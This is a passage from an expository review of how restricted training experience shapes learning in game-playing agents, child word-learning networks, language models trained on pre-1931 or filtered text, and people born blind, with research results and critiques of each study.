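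Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs fail to represent circular groups, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. This is probably right in the strict sense of representation, but KataGo did carry some related information. Wang and colleagues compared its responses to a position with a circular group and to the same position with one stone changed to break the circle. A few channels in the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, and adding positions with circular groups to training changed the same channels. The original network may therefore have detected the circular group but used that information badly.

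The transformer lost too, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely one. They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing one back, even though the network's input marked the forbidden move. The network had probably learned to ignore that rule because it almost never affects who wins.

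### Out of reach or merely avoided

KataGo could have learned about rings of stones without outside help. Self-play can reach every position with a ring, and the rules of Go determine who should win from there. But the moves KataGo tended to choose led away from these positions, so the problem was exploration, as with the door that opens after 20 correct choices.

The Overcooked agents could not have learned how people cook by exploring. A program that controls both cooks can put them in any position that people get into, but the results of self-play are the same whether people prefer to walk round a kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. By the proof about the locked door, the trained agent will therefore be the same too. Deaf children in Managua also settled on arbitrary conventions, but they did so with the people they later talked to.

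An agent that has to work with strangers therefore needs either information about them or a way of playing that suits many kinds of partner. Carroll and colleagues used a model of human play to provide that information. Most later work has tried to develop agents that can play with many kinds of partner without recording people.

### Varied partners or varied kitchens

One common method, fictitious co-play, trains several self-play agents separately and saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then learns to cook with all of them, which exposes it to different conventions and levels of skill.

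This variety has limits, because every partner was trained to maximise the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent added onions to the tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. In *PopGen*'s tests, fictitious co-play agents stuck to serving, much as the self-play agent did.

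Other researchers deliberately train partners to be different. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this and tested four agents with 25 people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, only the agent trained with this method scored higher on average with them than an expert human partner did, and the difference was barely significant. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also exposes agents to varied, imperfect partners. Its agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to people's uneven experience of the game.

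In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept self-play and varied the kitchens instead. Their program could generate about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts. An agent that always cooks in one kitchen can memorise a routine, such as picking something up from the third square from the left. That routine fails when the kitchen changes, so an agent trained in many kitchens has to learn more general skills, such as finding the onions and keeping out of its partner's way.

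The agents trained in a single kitchen with varied or partly random partners scored zero in 100 new kitchens. This was a severe test, since they had never seen a second kitchen. The experiment with 80 people was fairer to them because it used two kitchens where they had trained and the varied-kitchen agent had not. The varied-kitchen agent still outscored fictitious co-play. It scored lower than E3T, which makes the partner partly random and trains the agent to predict the partner's actions, but people rated the varied-kitchen agent the better partner and collided with it less.

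Training in varied kitchens therefore helped agents with unfamiliar partners as well as unfamiliar places, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested it might. But combining it with E3T did badly at first. E3T agents that Jha and colleagues trained in varied kitchens averaged 28 points with new partners in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained in varied kitchens without E3T. The researchers suspect that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

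Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) successfully combined varied partners with varied environments in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens, saved versions from different stages of training, and trained a new agent with all of these partners. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does.

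Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a simpler game, in which two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. With new partners and new goal locations, an agent trained only with varied surroundings scored about half as much as the new agent, so varied surroundings had evidently not prevented private conventions. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six types of agent in the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used. The new agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, which had outscored an agent trained only with varied kitchens in the earlier experiment, so it isn't clear whether E3T or the new agent would do better with people.

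More varied training partners do not seem to explain the result. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, their agent's training partners differed in behavior about as much as those in fictitious co-play, and less than those trained to hold diverse conventions. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores with separately trained partners.

The new agent also represented whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. A simple classifier could identify the version from the agent's internal state, and became more accurate as the game went on. The same test failed on the agent trained only by self-play, so that agent apparently lacked this representation. In self-play, a partner is always exactly as skilled as the agent, so there is no difference in skill to learn about. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners, though, because only the new agent had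 the prediction task.

When people played, the classifier's estimates of their skill loosely matched their reported experience. The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a novice it tended to finish filling the other pot to ensure at least one soup. According to Zhang and colleagues, its internal state captures a partner's broad skill level better than the partner's specific intentions. All six of its training partners had learned to pursue the same score, so it might still put onions in the tomato soup.

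## Language models trained on narrow text

A self-play agent generates its own training data, whereas a language model learns from text its developers choose. They can restrict that text to transcripts of the speech around one child, books from before a certain year, or documents that leave out a particular subject.

A model trained on narrow text may lack a fact, such as who was president of the United States in 1936. It may lack a concept, such as that of a computer program, or it may be unable to acquire the concept even when the prompt explains it. Any of these can produce a wrong answer, so to find out which one did, researchers have to supply the missing fact or concept and test the model again.

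### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child sometimes wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child.

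One part of their network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. The chick researchers used a similar objective to link successive views of an object, but here it links sights to words. The network is given no labels showing which object a word refers to.

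In each test, the network received a word and four pictures, and its choice was the picture whose numbers best matched the word's. One test used 22 words and frames from the child's surroundings, and the other used 64 words and new pictures of single objects on a white background. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Network | Child's surroundings | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
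| Trained with frames and utterances mismatched | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained with a random, fixed visual part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Trained visual part plus labelled examples | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Mismatching the frames and utterances reduced the score almost to chance, so the network must have learned from how words and sights were paired. CLIP scored only five points higher on the child's surroundings, probably because a cluttered frame often shows several of the things named.

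The network did well with words such as "car" and "crib", which each cover things that look alike. It had trouble with "toy", which covers things that look very different, and with "hand". People mostly said "hand" when the child was playing with sand, so the network linked the word to sand.

On the new objects, the network scored above 50 per cent for only 16 of the 64 words. Some of the 64 words were very rare in the recordings; "kayak" and "pizza" occurred three times each, compared with 481 times for "ball". A simple classifier trained on labelled pictures scored 90.7 per cent (last row of the table), which suggests that the network's visual part could already distinguish most of the objects. The network's low scores seem to be due more to not knowing the objects' names than to lacking the visual concepts.

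The child also had the other 99 per cent of waking life, so this is not really a deprivation experiment. It shows that 61 hours can be enough to learn some words, but a failure could come from the limited recordings or from the way the network learns. The network had some advantages over a child, since it went through the recordings many times and received speech already divided into written words. It also benefited from the child's choices about where to look and what to pick up, much as the kitten in the gondola saw views produced by another kitten's walking. But it learned from separate still frames, which probably makes verbs harder to learn.

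### More children and more words

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to obtain about seven times as much data as the earlier study, from three children instead of one. They built separate training and test sets for each child, so researchers can check whether that study's result depended on one child's surroundings.

BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera recordings, had more than 800 hours from 31 children in an early 2025 version, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) reports about 1,500 hours for a later version. But the transcripts that *Baby Scale* uses, from 20 English-speaking families, contain only about 2.8 million words and parts of words. Vong and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, so the transcripts from all 20 families contain roughly as much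 language as one child hears in 5 to 17 months.

A better learning method can also improve results without more data. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Objects Before Words* that adults often name something that is out of view or surrounded by clutter. They gave a network a bias towards treating a scene as a set of objects and trained it on the same child's recordings. It scored 2.6 points higher than Vong and colleagues' network on a 15-word version of the test. The recordings therefore contained some information that the original network had missed.

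In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, compared with the trillions that ordinary models use. A child hears 2 to 7 million words a year and would take 14 to 50 years to hear 100 million, so only the smaller limit is close to what a young child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

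Speech addressed to children does not seem especially good for teaching networks grammar. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on such speech did not consistently help. However, *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with so little data, a model's behaviour mostly reflects its inductive bias. The untrained networks that could already tell the chicks' objects apart show how strong such a bias can be. A BabyLM model that learns grammar shows that grammar can be learned from that much text, but a child may learn it differently.

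### Models with no text after 1913 or 1930

Historians want language models without hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can make a modern model discuss the Munich Agreement of 1938 as if its training text had included nothing about the war that followed. They trained their Ranke-4B models only on text written before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. They write that such models reproduce a period's beliefs more reliably, but the article gives no measurements.

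Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, which they trained on 260 billion words and parts of words of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared talkie and several similar models with their own 1913 model, TypewriterLM. They asked each model about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, and counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information to what the question had said:

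| Model | Last year of text | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The two weakest models recalled almost nothing from before their cutoffs, so their failure to recall later events is weak evidence about the cutoff. Before it was trained to answer questions, talkie scored only 8.8 per cent on events before its cutoff. A model can therefore score low because it is bad at answering questions, even if it has learned the facts.

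Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on general knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

Poor transcription may account for some of the remaining gap. Software that reads scanned books makes many mistakes, and in controlled experiments a model trained on its raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Comparing Talkie with its twin therefore cannot separate the effects of transcription errors from those of a restricted range of text.

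Models trained on old text are also at a disadvantage when the test is in modern English. Luo and colleagues used a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and kept only timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing. TypewriterLM scored 36 per cent and GPT-2 XL, trained on text up to 2019, scored 48. When they had some of the questions rewritten in the style of the 1800s, the scores were 40 and 41. Neither version is neutral, but much of the apparent difference in common sense evidently came from how familiar each model was with the language of the test.

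A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still do poorly on questions about its own period. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past. On knowledge questions, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98.2. Model size probably matters more than the cutoff here, since Qwen2.5 7B, a small modern model, scored 25.5.

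### How later text gets in

The teams behind talkie and TypewriterLM failed to completely exclude text written after their models' cutoff dates. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws, although the researchers had filtered its training data for anachronisms. The current version has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

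Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications whose volumes had appeared over many years. The library catalogue had dated each publication by its first volume.

The table's low scores for later events probably understate leakage. Talkie's 0.9 per cent is about nine events out of 1,025, but it also failed on nearly half of the events before its cutoff, which it had far more opportunity to learn about. Its training text could easily have mentioned other later events that it failed to recall.

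Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by accepting only training answers whose words appeared in a historical passage, apart from common words such as "the" and "this".

A few leaked documents hardly affect the conclusion that these models lack most later facts. They matter much more for showing that a model produced a later idea independently, because a single leaked document could contain that idea.

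### Meeting a later idea

Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprisal, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, for example, the surprisal is 1.2 bits per byte. Surprisal increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measure cannot distinguish a missing fact from a missing concept, because either can make a description improbable.

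Talkie's predictions are not very consistent. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it predicted a second world war was unlikely and that 2026 would be a world of steamships and railways. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that one user got it to predict a world war in 1936. People in 1930 disagreed about the future, and a model trained on their writing can produce either view.

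A model can sometimes reasonably guess at the meaning of an unfamiliar term from its parts. Liu gave the model with an 1840 cutoff the start of a sentence about a "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese word for a train. The model continued that the carriage was named for its force of fire. An earlier model, whose training data contained much more late text, correctly identified it as a train. The 1840 model had the concepts of fire, wheels and carriages, but nothing in its answer suggests it had combined them into the concept of a train.

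Computer programming is a harder test, because there were no digital computers in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text several short Python programs as examples in the prompt and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The models did far worse than modern ones of the same design, though they slowly improved with more training computation. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

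In one problem, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but people used such ciphers long before 1930, so perhaps the model only had to learn a new notation for an idea already in its training text. The test is also lenient because it allows 100 attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the problem 63 per cent of the time.

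The modern models were trained on a great deal of code, so they didn't need to learn programming from the prompt. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that training on old text makes a model worse at learning new concepts. To test that, researchers could invent a system that appears in neither model's training data, explain it to both in plain language suited to each, and compare how well they use it.

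Recent words provide a simpler test of learning from the prompt. *KoAGE* (2026) asked commercial models to define new Korean words. Given only the word, the models correctly defined 34.7 per cent of those that appeared before their training cutoffs and 11.1 per cent of those that appeared later. Of the words they had missed, they could define 39.8 per cent of the earlier ones and 25.8 per cent of the later ones after seeing one example of how people use each word.

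Those models lacked the definitions but could often work them out. Working out a definition is easiest when a new word names a familiar thing or combines familiar ideas. It is less clear what happens when the concept is also new. The lower score for later words might mean that they were harder to work out, or that some of the earlier words had appeared in the training data and the models only had to recall them.

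### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon from the training data. They wanted to make models safe to release for anyone to download and modify. The experiment is the closest of these to controlled rearing, because the filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and trained for the same length of time on data from the same sources.

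The models had 6.9 billion adjustable weights and learned from 550 billion words and parts of words. The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main part of training. A more selective filter used a second network in the final part of training to keep harmless documents that contained such terms.

Testing for the missing knowledge was difficult because models can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from the options. On the standard test, choosing the longest of the four options every time would score 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this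 test. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, but not as far as those of models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training.

Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of reading comprehension, understanding of everyday physical situations, and knowledge of subjects such as law and history. The omitted knowledge apparently contributes little to these abilities. Similarly, monkeys raised without seeing faces still responded almost normally to scenes.

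O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models 1,000 questions about biology papers, with and without a summary of the paper in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary. They could use facts from it that they otherwise lacked, presumably because ordinary text had taught them to read a scientific passage. However, the researchers had designed the questions to be very easy for anyone with the summary, so a model might find the answer without understanding much of the biology. The test is good evidence that the models could use new facts, but weaker evidence that they could learn new concepts.

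Filtering also works less well for some kinds of content. Other researchers have removed abusive text from training data, but the resulting models did not consistently resist attempts to make them produce it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exact scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive does not depend on precise knowledge. If so, removing a kind of text creates a lasting gap only when the model can't learn the same thing from the remaining text.

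### Putting the subject back

In the next experiment, which resembled opening a kitten's closed eye, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models, training them further on a smaller set of documents about the missing subject. After 10,000 training steps and about 305 million words and parts of words, the models had recovered only a limited amount of the knowledge. When the researchers also put a relevant passage in the prompt, the fine-tuned models could answer the questions, as could models with every other defence they tested.

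The limited recovery isn't good evidence of a sensitive period, because the extra training was only about 0.06 per cent as long as the original training. If the documents that the filter removed were of average length, it removed more than 100 times as much text as the extra training supplied, although much of that text was probably harmless. A model that received the extra documents from the start might have learned no more from them. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would need to train two models on identical documents, with the missing subject spread throughout training for one and saved until the end for the other.

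The experiment helps distinguish knowledge a model never acquired from knowledge it has but does not use. Some of the unfiltered models had gone through a procedure that disrupts their internal activity when they process the dangerous subject. Fine-tuning these models on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly restored the knowledge. The same articles did not improve the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if those models had little knowledge to restore.

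O'Brien and colleagues also had a Claude model write false versions of the documents they had used for fine-tuning. They added these to the final part of some models' original training, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. This didn't clearly help, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores. The researchers think the documents, though false, may have made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

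### What retraining can and cannot change

Developers can retrain a model at any time and keep a copy of the original for comparison, whereas a kitten gets older while experimenters wait to see whether it recovers. If further training fails, developers can start again with random weights and better data.

But further training may change some of a model's representations more easily than others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares the year a model gives when asked with the year implied by its verb tenses. The stated year comes from late training and is easy to change with a prompt or fine-tuning. The implied year comes from the main part of training, closely matches the end of the training data, and is hard to change with either. Changing the relevant weights directly shifted the implied year but not the stated one.

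This resembles the lasting effects of early experience, although fine-tuning is usually brief and makes small adjustments. Networks trained first on blurred photographs recovered much better when the learning rate returned to its starting value. Longer training on recent text might likewise change how a language model uses tense.

Animals can also do more than these models to fill gaps in their experience. The face-deprived monkeys could look at faces once they had faces around them, and kittens could walk around and see what happened. Talkie cannot visit an airport or ask someone what a computer is unless its developers give it a way to do so. It reads descriptions of actions without performing them, just as text-only models read about colours without seeing any.

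Most of these models also learn without a partner that responds to them. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the BabyLM challenge has tried to supply one through a track in which a small model learns grammar by interacting with a larger one. The larger model has usually been trained on far more text than any parent has read, so the small model could get help that no child receives.

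## What blind people and text-only models know about sight

Like text-only models, people born blind have to learn about colours without seeing them. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He argued that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow, repeat the fact, and still believe that "yellow" referred to the flower's texture.

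Locke underestimated how much blind people can learn. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) cites earlier findings that a blind four-year-old knew that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind adults also know that red is more like orange than like blue.

### Sorting animals by appearance

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults on their knowledge of animals, many of which a blind person has little chance to touch. Each person sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures:

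| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The last column comes from the labels that sighted people gave their piles. For each animal, it equals

Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the total number of words in the labels and *nᵢ* is the number of times word *i* appears. This is the probability that two words picked at random from the labels are the same.

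Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, even though colour is the easiest feature to describe. If blind people learned about animals mainly by memorising descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

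The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. More than half of the blind group said that sharks have scales, like other fish, while most sighted people said that they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference led to the right answer more often than sight did.

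Some of the blind participants' knowledge must have come from specific facts. Fifteen of the 20 judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, which nobody can infer just from knowing that both are mammals.

The argument from colour has a weakness, because people may seldom mention a feature even if it is easy to describe. Sighted people have little reason to tell one another that swans are white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made a similar objection in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, after analysing subtitles. If blind people rarely hear about animals' colours, their poor knowledge of those colours doesn't show that they fail to learn from descriptions. The mistakes about fur and giraffes are better evidence of inference.

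Touch also helps. According to *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle when participants had to convey a word by gesture alone. The groups did not differ for objects people can handle.

### Why things have the colours they do

Knowing an object's colour is different from understanding why it has that colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested both in 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind group said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted group.

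The groups were much more alike when they judged whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books. The researchers then described objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could have remembered. These included green gems that the islanders used for power. The researchers asked how likely the next object of each kind was to be the same colour. Both groups again expected a match for natural objects and for manufactured objects whose colour had a purpose.

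For familiar objects, blind people distinguished natural things from ordinary manufactured ones a little less sharply than sighted people did. The researchers found no such difference for the invented objects. People therefore seem to have learned more about particular objects by seeing them, while language was enough for them to learn the general principles.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. Both groups gave a fairy tale book more colours than an instruction manual. Their estimates were closely correlated with other people's ratings of how useful it would be for each object to have many colours (0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people). But the two groups explained their answers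 differently. One sighted person said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while one blind person said that colours grab a child's attention.

Blind people may also know an object's colour but make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

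### Where the brain stores colour knowledge

Blind and sighted people both know that strawberries are red, but *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) found that their brains store such facts in only partly the same way. One region, near the front of the left temporal lobe, supported knowledge of objects' colours in both groups, while other regions did so only in sighted people. Sighted people therefore seem to store this knowledge in two forms, one from seeing and one from language and reasoning, whereas people born blind have only the latter.

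The two stores appear to work together. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 33 stroke patients, who looked at grey pictures of fruits and vegetables in a scanner and judged whether each was normally red. Activity in colour-related visual cortex reflected the objects' usual colours less closely in patients with more damage to the fibres that connect this cortex to the front of the left temporal lobe. These patients also tended to know less about objects' colours. The results are correlational, but they held after the researchers allowed for the total amount of brain damage.

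The visual store can form without language. Chinese Academy of Sciences' *How Do Macaque Brains Represent Object Color Knowledge?* (2024) reports that macaques, which have no language, also know the usual colours of objects and store this knowledge in brain areas that process colour. Liu and colleagues' patients learned colours through both sight and language, so their visual cortex may have come to rely on a connection that monkeys do not need.

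### Learning faces through sound

Images can be described in words, but a machine can also convert them directly into sound. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022) used a device called EyeMusic to teach seven adults born blind to recognise six cartoon faces. EyeMusic shrinks an image to 50 by 30 pixels and plays it column by column from left to right. Higher pixels have a higher pitch, brighter ones are louder, and each colour has its own musical instrument.

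The participants had already used the device for more than 50 hours, mostly with simple shapes. They then spent about 12 hours learning the faces, first in horizontal strips and then whole. Brain scans showed a stronger response to the learned faces than to scrambled ones in the fusiform gyrus, close to where sighted people have a face-selective region. The response was also stronger to learned, upright faces than to unfamiliar or upside-down ones. Human voices did not activate this part of the brain, although blind people rely on voices to recognise one another. The region therefore seems to respond to the shape of a face rather than to anything that identifies a person.

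Arbel and colleagues conclude that the region's preference for faces can survive lifelong blindness, independently of previous perceptual experience. The claim about previous experience goes too far, because their participants had 12 hours of training on faces and had presumably felt their own faces all their lives. The experiment shows that face-related cortex can use information about faces that comes through hearing. This is compatible with the results from monkeys raised without seeing faces if the region needs some experience of faces, but not necessarily visual experience.

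### How models rate sensations they have never had

Language models can answer many of the same questions as blind people, although a text-only model lacks touch and hearing as well as sight. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Six scales were for how much people experience what a word refers to through a particular sense, such as smell. Five were for how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. The other seven covered qualities such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine.

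People don't always agree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it did:

| Scales | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven on other qualities | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
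| Six on the senses | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Five on movement | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All four models did worse on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also found that the models trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-3.5's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.27 and GPT-4's at 0.76. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on scales that were more closely related to vision.

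This is suggestive, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI had not disclosed. Gemini had learned from images too, yet it fell short of people on all six senses. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether they learn from images.

A low score may also mean that a model has relevant information but uses the rating scale badly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They calculated how far apart each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's ratings, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after they fine-tuned the model on people's ratings of other words.

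The fine-tuning included no images, sounds or movements. It could have taught the model how people use the scales, but not whether each of the 1,572 test words involves sound or touch. The model must have learned much of that earlier. The improvement carried over between English and Dutch, but fine-tuning on questions and answers did little to improve the ratings. This makes it less likely that the model had come to understand sensation better in general.

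GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before fine-tuning, its visual ratings had a slightly negative correlation with people's. Evidently, a model trained on images can still give poor visual ratings, and such ratings don't prove that it lacks visual knowledge.

Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about colourful objects to GPT-4. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individual people, whether blind or sighted. The researchers then compared the difference in colours within pairs of similar objects, such as the fairy tale book and the manual. GPT-4's answers correlated more strongly with those of blind people (0.60) than with those of sighted people (0.23), but the gap is uncertain because there were only 30 pairs. Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as a text-only model, whereas Xu and colleagues classify it as trained on images, so its knowledge may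 not have come from text alone.

GPT-4's explanations are even less informative about how it reached its answers. Its explanation for instruction manuals included the claim that "most I've seen" have a base colour, and that phrase presumably comes from text written by people who had seen some.

### Whether all capable learners converge

Some theorists think that all capable systems converge on one model of reality, so they would expect such gaps to close. Huh and colleagues (2024) call this view the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. The hypothesis treats text and images as two such shadows of the same world.

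According to this hypothesis, a text-only model with enough data and capacity should eventually represent colours much as a model trained on images does. Any remaining differences would be a sign that the text-only model had not finished learning. Some supporters of convergence expect these differences to be haphazard, because a model can depart from the one correct representation in many ways.

Bosch and colleagues expect learners to agree only where their constraints overlap, so they predict that a learner without sight will keep differing from others in systematic ways, some of which may suit its circumstances. They call this the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, after a biological term for the world as a particular kind of animal experiences it. They accept that some representations may be universal. For example, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

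The argument about the locked door implies that text can replace sight only if what people write depends on what the world looks like. It often does, because most writers can see, so agreement between text and image models is weak evidence for either hypothesis. As Bosch and colleagues point out, people also take the photographs and choose the categories used to train image models, so these models share much of the human environment.

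Some recent findings favour convergence. Bosch and colleagues cite Chen and Bonner (2025), who found that vision networks share general-purpose features that depend little on a network's design or task. They also cite Doerig and colleagues (2025), who reported that high-level visual representations in the human brain align with those of large language models. Doerig also helped to write the Umwelt paper. Wu and colleagues' result also favours convergence, since their model already had much of the information it needed to match people's sensory ratings.

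Other findings favour the Umwelt hypothesis. The models in Xu and colleagues' study had more trouble with the senses and movement than with other qualities, as one would expect if missing experience leaves specific gaps. Bosch and colleagues also cite evidence that better-performing networks do not necessarily resemble brains more closely. In a 2026 study by Gifford and colleagues, networks that accurately predicted the brain's responses to natural scenes failed to do so for artificial images, so a network that resembles the brain on familiar images may still differ from it on others.

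The results from blind people fit neither hypothesis perfectly. Their mistakes about animals were systematic, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. But when they sorted animals by colour, a blind person's piles correlated on average at only 0.18 with the blind group's, hardly more than the 0.12 with the sighted group's. Blind people had not developed a shared alternative to the sighted arrangement. Many may have been guessing, which is closer to the haphazard error that supporters of convergence expect.

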